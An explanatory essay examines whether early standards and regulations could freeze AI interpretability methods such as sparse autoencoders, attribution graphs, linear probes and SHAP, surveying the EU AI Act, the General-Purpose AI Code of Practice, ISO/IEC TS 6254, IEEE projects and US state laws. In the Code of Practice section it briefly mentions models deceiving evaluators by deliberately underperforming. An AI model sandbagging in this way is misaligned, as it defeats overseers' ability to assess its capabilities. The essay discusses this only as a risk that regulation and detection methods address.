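# Would early standards freeze AI interpretability methods?

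## Interpretability methods and how a method becomes a requirement

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model's internal workings produce its outputs. A language model learns its procedures in training. Its developers do not write these procedures and mostly do not understand them, so researchers build tools to study them. The tools change quickly. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic studied single artificial neurons in 2022 and 2023, Anthropic turned to a tool called the sparse autoencoder (SAE) in late 2023, and by 2024 both companies had applied it to their large models. In March 2025 Anthropic published a newer tool, the attribution graph.

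Suppose that an audit standard written at some point in this sequence contained this invented clause: "the developer shall report sparse autoencoder features related to deception." An auditor could check compliance, and two developers' reports would at least look alike. But five years later the clause would still require sparse autoencoder features, even if nobody still thought they were the best way to find deception. Developers would keep training sparse autoencoders, and hiring people to train them, to comply with the clause. Whether early standards of this kind would hold the field to methods it would otherwise drop depends partly on what the methods do and partly on how a technique from a research paper becomes a requirement.

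### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that change them. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) calls the series of activations at one position the residual stream, the model's running state for that token. Most layers have two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which uses many artificial neurons to process information within each position.

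Interpreting a network one neuron at a time is difficult because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Shu and colleagues mention one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated that this can happen in very small networks. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "is written in French", that the model represents as a direction in the space of activations.

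Three features can share two dimensions, for example, if each is represented by an arrow of length 1 and the arrows point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation is the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, so if only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The dot product of the activation with a feature's arrow (multiply matching coordinates and add) gives a reading of that feature's strength, with negative results counted as zero. Here the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, so the readings are 2, 0 and 0, which match the true strengths exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fails when all three features are present at equal strength. The arrows then cancel, the activation is (0, 0), and no method of reading can distinguish that from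 the absence of all three. Superposition works well only while features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a real model nobody knows the arrows in advance. An SAE is a small network that estimates them, by rewriting each activation x as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In a notation close to that of Shu and colleagues, it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

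Encoder: f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Df + c

Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix E and the offsets b determine how strongly each of the m dictionary items is present, and the columns of D are the items' directions. There are far more items than coordinates in x. The first term of the loss measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which penalizes all feature activity with strength α. Without this penalty, the SAE could reproduce activations without disentangling anything, but if α is too high, the SAE discards information.

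Suppose an SAE has learned exactly the three arrows above, with b and c at zero and α at 0.1. For x = (2, 0), it gives f = (2, 0, 0) and x̂ = (2, 0). The reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the first and second features are both present at strength 2, then x = (1, 1.73). The dot products are 1, 1 and −2, so f = (1, 1, 0) and x̂ = (0.5, 0.87). The squared error is 1 and the loss is 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2. The SAE activates the right two features but gives each half its true strength, because their arrows are not perpendicular.

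Even in the first case, training would make the strength slightly wrong. A strength of 1.95 instead of 2 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but takes 0.005 off the penalty, so the wrong value gives a lower loss. Shi and colleagues catalogue several variants designed to address this fault and others. Gated SAEs use separate steps to detect a feature and estimate its strength. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the few largest values, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each dictionary item. Matryoshka SAEs train smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones to keep general features from splitting into narrow ones.

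All of these are sparse autoencoders, but they can produce different dictionaries from the same model, as can different choices of m. A person or another model then labels each item by looking at the texts on which it is active. The opening clause does not specify the variant, the dictionary size, the layer, the labeller, or how close to "deception" a label has to come. Shi and colleagues call dictionary items "latents" rather than "features" because it is uncertain whether the items match the model's own features.

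### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE breaks an activation into parts. It leaves open what the model then does with the parts. For that, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders, which have the same shape as an SAE and a different target: a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and tries to produce the MLP's output. Its loss is ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus a sparsity penalty. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how active it is, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is then a simple product:

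(activity of the earlier feature) × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)

The first factor depends on the prompt, while the second is a fixed number that anyone can compute from the transcoders' weights. If the second factor is 0.5 and the earlier feature is active at strength 3, the later feature receives 1.5. If the earlier feature is inactive, the later feature receives nothing by this route.

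Attribution graphs extend this idea to a whole model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the second paper's prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

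The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For Haiku it had 30 million features. They substitute the transcoder for the model's MLPs to get the replacement model. The imitation is imperfect. For a smaller test model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. So for each prompt they add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and position, and hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original's output on that one prompt. But nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the graph doesn't show why attention moved information where it did.

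Then they draw the graph, whose nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. Each edge's weight is the activity of the source node times the strength of its connection to the target, much as in the formula above. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so a pruning algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for roughly 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds are arbitrary and that they chose them by hand.

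Finally, a person groups related features and names the groups. In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". The graph comes from the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features in their place, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

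The researchers who developed attribution graphs treat the method as provisional. Lindsey and colleagues call the field "pre-paradigmatic" and admit that their notion of a feature is still fuzzy. Ameisen and colleagues think it likely that better methods than cross-layer transcoders will appear. A standard that required attribution graphs would lock in a method that its developers expect to replace.

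### Probes, patching, LIME and SHAP

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea. To build a probe for deception, a researcher collects activations from examples labelled honest or deceptive and fits weights w and an offset b so that w·x + b is positive for the deceptive ones. This takes little compute, but a probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for, and a successful probe shows that the information is present without showing that the model uses it. An unsuccessful probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a nonlinear reading may still recover it. Shi and colleagues analyse two features that share a single dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. A linear reading never accounts for more than half of the variance of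 either feature, however rare the features are, while a reading with a ReLU becomes almost perfect as they become rarer.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses an activation. In the procedure described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. Copying an activation from a run that produces a behaviour into a run that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. When two components can each produce the behaviour alone, the test for necessity may miss both.

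LIME and SHAP are older methods that explain a prediction after the fact, without examining the model's internals. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method varies an input many times, for instance by deleting words, and records the model's output for each variant. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host".

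*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which assigns each input an importance value for one prediction. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. The players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. If a lender's model predicts a 30% risk of default on average and 50% for one applicant, the SHAP values for that applicant's inputs, such as income and age, add up to 20 percentage points.

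*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) places LIME and SHAP in a line of research on why a model made a particular decision, and work on internal mechanisms in a later line on how a model solves a whole class of problems. Most standards use the word "explainability", which is broader than interpretability and covers any way of making the reasons for a system's behaviour understandable to people. A developer could therefore satisfy many explainability clauses with SHAP, without examining the model's activations.

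### From a paper to an obligation

A technique can become an obligation by several routes, and most of them have little or no legal force of their own.

| Route | Formal force | Why people follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Binding on everyone in scope | Fines and exclusion from the market |
| Harmonised standard | Voluntary | Following it counts as compliance with the statute |
| Code of practice | Voluntary | It is the easiest way to show a regulator that one is complying |
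| Regulator's guidance | Usually not binding | The office that wrote it also decides whom to investigate |
| Voluntary specification | None | Customers, insurers and public buyers put it into contracts |
| Auditor's checklist | None outside the audit | Without the tick there is no certificate |
| Common tooling | None | Anything else takes more time and money |

Harmonised standards are the voluntary texts that come closest to being law. The European Commission asks one or more of the recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Ombudsman, a manufacturer that relies on the cited standard automatically counts as complying with the corresponding law. Lawyers call this the presumption of conformity. Article 40 of the AI Act applies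 it to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models, as far as the standard covers the legal requirement in question. The first such standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, was cited in 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

No provider has to use a harmonised standard, but one that uses another method must persuade the authorities that it meets the law, pay for making that case, and risk losing it. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that legislators gave two reasons, the late arrival of harmonised standards and delay in setting up national authorities. This is good evidence that providers rely heavily on the standards, because their lateness would hardly have been a reason to postpone the duties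 if providers could easily do without them.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, that some AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the consultation went well, with any comments from the consultation left for the next version. Under this faster procedure, a valid objection that a named method was already out of date might not change the first edition. The quality management standard did go through a formal vote, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

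Codes of practice work in a similar way, with fewer legal procedures. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a planned voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, intended to help providers meet mandatory duties under the AI Act. Although companies could comply in other ways, a cautious one will probably follow the code.

Tooling is the least visible way for a method to become a requirement. The open-source library *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, computes attribution graphs for any model that has ready-made transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used existing transcoders for the Qwen-3 models this way. Reusing tools is sensible and saves a lot of work, but it also makes existing methods the easiest choice for the next researcher.

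One route can also lead to another. Suppose SAEs become popular and somebody releases a good library for them. A regulator then mentions them in guidance as an example of good practice. An auditor, who needs items that staff can tick, adds the example to a checklist. A standards committee surveys industry practice, finds the checklist item, and writes it into a standard as the opening clause, although nobody ever decided that SAEs should be compulsory.

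### Technique, outcome and process

The clause could take other forms. As it stands it is a technique-naming requirement, a rule about which method the developer must use. An outcome requirement fixes what the developer must show and leaves the method open:

"The developer shall show that it can detect at least 90% of the model's deceptive answers, on test cases chosen by the auditor, with false alarms on no more than 1% of honest answers."

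A developer could meet this requirement with an SAE, a probe, a method that never looks inside the model, or something nobody has invented yet. Designing the test then becomes the hard part, because somebody has to decide what counts as a deceptive answer, collect the cases, and keep the developer from training on them.

A process requirement governs how the developer goes about the work:

"The developer shall record which methods it used to look for deception and why it chose them over the alternatives, and shall review that choice every year."

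A requirement that developers record their choice of method still applies however techniques change. It is also the easiest kind of requirement to satisfy on paper, since a developer can comply by recording a poor choice.

Real texts often mix the forms. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned certain systems that can generate non-consensual intimate images unless they have adequate safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) reports that, under the Act's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they keep up with the state of the art and the provider can show that they stop the banned outputs or make them sufficiently rare. Refusal training and output filtering are among the examples. The passage combines an outcome, a state-of-the-art clause and an illustrative list of techniques. A clause can also in effect require a technique without naming it. If a clause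 set a minimum for "the share of activation variance that the dictionary reconstructs", only something very like an SAE could satisfy it.

### How to recognise ossification

Ossification means that rules and habits keep a method in required or routine use after better methods exist. To show that the opening clause had this effect, one would need evidence that developers still use sparse autoencoders for the task, that a better alternative is available to them, and that the rule is why they haven't switched.

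Continued use of a method is weak evidence that a standard froze it, since old methods often survive because they work. Calling a method "better" requires a task and a baseline, meaning a simpler or less resource-intensive method to compare it with. For example, a test could measure whether an SAE catches more deceptive answers than a linear probe at the same false alarm rate. The hardest part is showing that the standard caused the continued use. Developers may keep SAEs because their staff know them and their software supports them, in which case they would keep using them even if the clause were deleted.

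Comparing developers who are subject to the clause with those who are not would help show whether it keeps SAEs in use. Suppose that in 2030 there are twenty developers, ten of them subject to the clause, and that all twenty have access to a detector that beats SAEs on an agreed test. If nine of the ten under the clause still train SAEs and only two of the others do, the clause is the likely explanation. If eight of the others do, it probably is not. Repealing the clause would give a second check, because use that depended on it should fall soon afterwards. Neither comparison would be conclusive, since the developers under the clause might be larger, older or more cautious, but either would be better evidence than the mere presence of an old technique in a standard.

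Compliance practices can also freeze while research keeps moving. A developer might run an SAE once a year for the auditor, file the results, and do its real work with something else. That would be wasteful but wouldn't hold the field back much. Research suffers if the rule draws away people, money and computing power that would have gone into alternatives, so it matters how many resources the required technique needs. Training a linear probe takes one supervised fit for each property. Shi and colleagues report that a full open suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

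## What existing standards and guidance say about methods

The clause about sparse autoencoder features is invented, but standards bodies, regulators and legislatures have already published texts on how to explain and test AI systems. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, from the European think tank interface, describes a difficulty their drafters faced. Rules that are too specific become obsolete before anyone implements them, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. In response, some drafters listed methods without requiring any of them, while others required the state of the art and left companies to work out what that was.

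### ISO/IEC TS 6254: a catalogue of methods

The most detailed catalogue of methods is TS 6254, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025. ISO and IEC are international bodies that jointly write information technology standards. TS 6254 covers all kinds of machine learning models and does not distinguish interpretability from explainability.

ISO publishes a technical specification (TS) when a subject is still developing and a full international standard would be premature. Following one is voluntary, but the introduction to TS 6254 offers practical guidance on regulatory compliance, including a "non-exhaustive" list of approaches that organisations can use to meet legal requirements. In ISO documents, "can" marks a possibility, while "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a developer that chose a method missing from the list would not be breaking any rule in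 it.

The catalogue fills about half of the main text and has four large families of methods, plus a short section on explaining data. Empirical analysis means studying a system through its errors, specially built datasets, or ablation, which is removing a component and observing what changes. Post hoc methods analyse a model after training. Local ones, such as LIME and SHAP, explain one prediction, and global ones explain how the model makes predictions in general. Inherently interpretable components are parts that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. Architecture- and task-driven methods build the explanation into the system, for example by making it work in several steps or produce a rationale alongside its answer.

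Some newer techniques fit these families better than others. An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one output, which makes it a local post hoc explanation. A sparse autoencoder is harder to place. Its dictionary shows things the model may represent, but a global explanation must by definition explain how the model determines its predictions, which a dictionary alone doesn't do. Because the list of families is not exhaustive, a poor fit does not exclude the method.

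The vocabulary could cause more trouble than the list, because a rule can favour an older method without naming it. ISO/IEC defines a feature as a measurable property of an object or event, and a feature-based explanation as one that accounts for a model's behaviour in terms of its input features, such as income and age in a loan application. Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a direction in a model's activations. If a regulator borrowed the ISO definition and required a "feature-based explanation", a table of SHAP values would clearly comply, but a report on SAE features might not.

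Under TS 6254, explanations for end users may also put comprehension and control ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That is reasonable for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again, but it would be a poor basis for a safety audit, where auditors look inside the model to find out what it actually does.

The contrastive explanations method (CEM), which IBM researchers introduced in 2018, appears in the document's table of contents, definitions or abbreviations, but sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and linear probes do not. CEM explains a single decision by a classifier by searching for the smallest part of the input that is enough to produce that decision, and for the smallest addition that would change it. For an image of a handwritten 3, the addition might be the strokes that would turn it into an 8. A variant called CEM-MAF works with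 recognisable attributes of an image, such as whether a face is smiling.

The ISO/IEC draft of March 2025 had abbreviations for both versions of CEM and one for computer vision. The editors dropped computer vision before publication and kept both CEM abbreviations. The list gives some idea of the delay, because it includes a method from 2018 but none of the tools that Anthropic and OpenAI took up from 2023 onwards. Age isn't a defect in itself, and CEM may still suit the classifiers its inventors designed it for.

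### How long a text can stand unchanged

ISO reviews a technical specification within three years of publication and a full international standard within five. The first review of TS 6254 is therefore due by September 2028. European bodies sometimes adopt ISO's specifications, but this does not add a second review. According to CEN's *Review of Technical Specifications*, CEN reviews its own specifications after three years but leaves ISO to review those it has adopted from ISO. If ISO confirms the original, the European copy counts as confirmed too.

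Anthropic went from sparse autoencoders to attribution graphs in about a year and a half. A specification published when it adopted sparse autoencoders would have been out of date for more than a year before its three-year review was due. The committee can also end a review by confirming the text unchanged.

References between documents can add further delay. TS 6254 depends on the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI terminology. Under ISO/IEC rules, a dated reference refers only to the edition cited, while an undated one refers to the latest edition. If a statute or contract cited "ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025" under the same rule and ISO revised the catalogue in 2028, the legal obligation would not change until someone amended the statute or contract. A drafter can avoid this by leaving out the year, but that would bind companies to a text that nobody has written yet.

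In February 2024 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes standards, approved IEEE 2894, a guide to explainable AI. Its lifecycle is even longer, at ten years, so it can remain active until 2034 without a revision. The guide defines explainable AI and covers the types of method, when each type applies, and ways of evaluating performance. In IEEE's terminology a guide suggests alternative approaches, and a company can follow it without adopting any particular one.

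### P2976 and the definition of "explainable"

IEEE is developing a more ambitious standard, P2976, titled *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would set mandatory and optional requirements for recognising a method, algorithm or system as explainable. It would also distinguish partially explainable systems from "fully or strongly" explainable ones.

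IEEE authorised the project in February 2021 and again in November 2025, when it kept nearly the same scope but dropped a plan to define data formats in XML. The working group has no approved standard so far. The delay may reflect how hard it is to agree on what counts as an explanation, though committees are slow for many other reasons.

P2976 could affect the choice of technique more than TS 6254 does, because it would give a pass or fail. Suppose, as an illustration, that the committee required an explanation to divide each output completely into contributions from the inputs. SHAP would pass automatically, because its values always add up in this way. A linear probe for deception would fail, because it does not explain an output. People could dispute whether an attribution graph passes, because its contributions add up only if the error nodes are included.

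A buyer who knew little about this might then write "fully explainable under IEEE 2976" into a contract. The supplier would have a reason to use SHAP, whatever the buyer was worried about. The committee could avoid this by requiring tests of whether an explanation helps people with a specified task, such as predicting the system's next mistake. The committee's published scope would permit either kind of requirement.

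### The EU Code of Practice

ISO and IEEE wrote for AI systems in general, while the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the kind of model that interpretability researchers mostly study. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts wrote the voluntary Code, and providers that sign it can show that they comply with the AI Act by following it. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the most advanced models.

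*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that providers of such models accept as best at any given time. Signatories commit to evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimation that are at least state-of-the-art, so they may have to go beyond what the industry has settled on. Neither definition includes a list of techniques or a date. Whether clauses like this work in practice is a separate problem, but they don't tie anyone to a method by name.

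The Code also lets a provider use a method less advanced than the state of the art if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. If a provider shows that another approach gives equal or better safety more efficiently, the Code treats this as an advance in the state of the art that others should consider adopting.

Samwald and colleagues do name some methods as examples of model evaluations, including question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, tasks, simulations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also mention human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people to do something, and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. An evaluator can do all of this by observing a model's behaviour. The chapter does not mention sparse autoencoders or attribution graphs.

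Their absence is most noticeable in the passages on deception, the subject of the invented clause. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately underperforming. The examples are practical adjustments to the test, such as giving the model more computing time or better tools, fine-tuning it and changing the prompts. A provider could use a probe or an SAE, and might have to if one became the best method available, but the provider would have to judge for itself whether one had.

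### Access to internals without a required method

The chapter does provide for people who want to look inside a model. Samwald and colleagues require that evaluation teams have adequate access, including, "as appropriate", to activations, gradients and logits. Gradients show how an output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly, and logits are the raw scores the model gives each possible next token. The same provision covers independent evaluators from outside the company.

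Giving evaluators access to activations is a good way to support interpretability without choosing a technique. They can train a linear probe, apply an SAE, or try a method that nobody has published yet. However, read access is not enough for activation patching, which also requires overwriting activations, and the phrase "as appropriate" leaves room for disagreement about how much access a particular evaluation needs.

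Time and money will also influence the choice of method. The drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. In that time, an outside team could train a few probes or work with a dictionary that the provider had already trained. Training a full suite of SAEs from scratch would be much harder, given how much computing power the suite for Gemma 2 took. A rule that leaves the method open but sets a short deadline may therefore favour methods that are cheap or already available.

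Samwald and colleagues also list a "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of systemic risk that signatories have to consider when they work out which risks their model might pose. The drafters set no minimum level of explainability and prescribe no way to measure it. A provider could respond with interpretability research, but it could also restrict how people use the model or monitor it more closely.

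If the Code favours any method of seeing how a model works, it is reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons towards an answer. Samwald and colleagues provide for outside evaluators to see chains of thought where they exist, and suggest reasoning traces as a way to make evaluations more transparent. They also list less legible reasoning among the changes a provider might have to report to the regulator. These are examples and rights of access, so they don't require anyone to rely on the chain of thought as evidence, but they could give it an advantage over methods the Code never mentions. A chain of thought may not represent the model's inner workings, which the drafters partly anticipated by saying they want traces that do.

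### Named techniques in the Code's security rules

The same drafters were much more specific about computer security. An appendix to the chapter lists 802.1x network authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and storage of encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a dedicated security chip. The drafters were probably more specific here because security engineers have used these tools for years and broadly agree on what they do.

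Samwald and colleagues attach each technique to an objective. For example, the objective might be to prevent unauthorised access to stored model parameters, with encryption as the listed technique. A signatory may replace most of the listed techniques with alternatives that achieve the same objectives, but it must justify each change in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models.

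An interpretability clause could take the same form: "detect deceptive answers, through sparse autoencoder features or an alternative that achieves the same objective." Unlike the original clause, this would let a developer switch methods without waiting for an amendment. It would be harder to apply than the security version, though. An auditor can check whether another form of encryption keeps data secret, but there is no agreed test of whether one method detects deception as well as another. Without such a test, a cautious developer would still use the technique named in the clause.

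### How the Code handles change

Several provisions push signatories to keep their methods current. Samwald and colleagues require providers to assess their overall safety framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. Providers must also update their report on a model if new developments, such as a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation methods, seriously undermine their case that its risks are acceptable. A further process requirement is to keep a record, which the AI Office can request, of why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method.

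The Code has no such timetable. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. They also wanted to allow emergency updates in rare cases and called on the AI Office to publish continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops.

That guidance could be useful, since "the forefront of research" is too vague to help a compliance officer much. It could also introduce a technique into the system with little debate. If the AI Office wrote that sparse autoencoders were one way to meet the state-of-the-art requirement for detecting deception, providers would pay attention. The office could withdraw the example much more easily than a committee could revise an international standard, but someone there would have to be responsible for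 checking whether it was still current. The chairs were concerned that the AI Office lacked the capacity to follow developments at the frontier, and they proposed a dedicated foresight unit.

### European standards still to come

The AI Act itself is general about explanation. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 14, on human oversight, refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available" without naming any. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) cites an analysis which concluded that the Act's abstract provisions make it difficult to define specific metrics for explainability.

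Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such provisions into requirements an engineer can check. The first for the Act, on quality management, covers how a provider organises and documents its work. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* gives August 2027 or later as the expected date for standards on general-purpose models, and providers can rely on the Code until then.

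A harmonised standard has a stronger legal effect than the Code. Following the standard creates a presumption of conformity, while adherence to the Code, as Samwald and colleagues acknowledge, is not conclusive evidence of compliance. An example that was harmless in the Code could therefore become the safest legal option if a committee copied it into a standard. Committees also like to build on existing texts, and TS 6254 already has a long list of methods.

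### Banks and model risk

Financial supervisors were regulating the use of models before AI regulators existed. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. They called on banks to establish that a model was conceptually sound, monitor it in use, compare its predictions with actual results, and have it challenged by people with enough knowledge and independence to criticise it. Because the guidance did not name an explanation technique, banks could use LIME and SHAP when they appeared five and six years later.

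In September 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published *Managing explanations*, a paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues on how financial regulators can deal with AI models that are hard to explain. They found that rules on model risk seldom mention explainability explicitly. More often the rules imply it, because a bank can hardly meet their requirements on documentation, validation and independent review without understanding its model.

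Pérez-Cruz and colleagues discuss SHAP and LIME as common tools and warn that such explanations can be inaccurate or unstable. LIME varies the input at random, so two runs on the same loan application can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The paper suggests that regulators might accept less explainable models where these perform better, as long as banks assess and manage the risks. A rule requiring SHAP would do little to address these concerns, because a bank could produce the required values without understanding its model much better. Supervisors have generally left such techniques out of their rules on model risk, whereas the US rules on refusing credit come with a sample checklist of reasons.

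### State laws and the coming audits

In the United States, the most relevant laws on frontier models are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks.

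The Californian wording requires a description, so a developer could explain that it had considered TS 6254 and used something else. But because the wording refers to standards, a new standard can gain some legal relevance in California without action by the legislature. If ISO or IEEE recommended sparse autoencoders, every large developer would have to decide how to address the recommendation in a public document. Some would find it easier to follow the recommendation than to explain why they had not.

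Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Unlike the other two laws, it could create demand for checklists. An auditing firm has to examine several developers consistently, train staff who are not interpretability researchers, and defend its work if a model later causes harm. A list of yes-or-no questions helps with all three.

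Qualifications tend to disappear when someone turns guidance into such a list. "Approaches that can be used include SHAP" becomes "Has the developer applied SHAP?", and the list leaves out the word "non-exhaustive", which appears in the original document's introduction. The auditor could add a box for alternative methods, but would then need someone able to judge them. Timing is also a problem, because auditors preparing for 2028 will look for published lists before ISO has completed the first review of TS 6254.

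### Whether any text already fixes a technique

| Text | Status | Treatment of techniques | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Voluntary specification | Lists options, with some older methods by name | By September 2028 |
| IEEE 2894 | Voluntary guide | Describes types of method and where they apply | Revision needed by 2034 |
| IEEE P2976 | Project without a published standard | Would set requirements for the label "explainable" | None yet |
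| EU Code, safety chapter | Voluntary way to show compliance | Requires the state of the art and gives examples | No fixed date; drafters suggested every two years |
| SR 11-7 | US supervisory guidance from 2011 | Leaves the method open | No fixed date |
| California SB 53 | Binding law | Refers to standards and best practices in general | When legislators choose |

None of the provisions described here requires or recommends that developers use sparse autoencoders or attribution graphs. The risk that official standards will lock interpretability research into these techniques is therefore a future one, unless some other text already does so.

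The risk of freezing is more immediate for older explanation methods. TS 6254, which offers help with regulatory compliance, already includes CEM, and the document's definition of a feature suits SHAP better than it suits research on model internals. Using the method or the definition is still voluntary, so the effect depends on whether regulators, buyers and auditors start to rely on them.

Several upcoming decisions could change this. European committees may have standards for general-purpose models ready from August 2027, Illinois will need auditors in 2028, and IEEE could finish P2976 at any time. The people drafting these texts can still choose whether to name a technique, and it is easiest to object before they publish.

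## The economic theory of early standards

Suppose a committee names sparse autoencoders in a standard, and a better method appears a year later. Laboratories could switch to it before the committee updates the standard. Since the 1980s, economists have studied why users of a technology often fail to switch to a better one, usually taking keyboards, computers or railways as examples. Many of the same advantages and drawbacks apply when a laboratory chooses an interpretability method.

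### Why laboratories might stay

Many products are worth more to each user when more people use compatible ones. Economists call this a network benefit. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway track gauges, which are more valuable to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one. A laboratory that uses SAEs likewise gains when others do, because it can download their dictionaries, compare its results with theirs and send papers to reviewers who know the method.

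Switching also has its own costs, because the laboratory has to learn the new method, rewrite software and repeat old measurements so that it can still follow trends. According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, users can get stuck with the old technology unless the discounted future gains from the new one exceed the cost of switching. Suppose that switching costs 8 once and brings a gain of 2 a year. The total gain easily exceeds the cost if the new method lasts ten years, but not if it lasts three. Fast progress can therefore make laboratories slower to switch, because they expect to switch again soon.

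The longer a laboratory uses a method, the more expensive it becomes to switch, because the laboratory builds up staff and tools that depend on it. If a laboratory hires five people to train SAEs, for example, switching would mean replacing their SAE skills and whatever software they had written.

The fourth reason is legal safety. Under the AI Act, a provider that departs from a harmonised standard has to prove that it complies with the Act, and a cautious compliance department may not want to try, even if the authorities would probably accept the new method. This is the only one of the four reasons that comes from the rule itself, so deleting the clause would leave the other three in place.

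### A worked example of adoption

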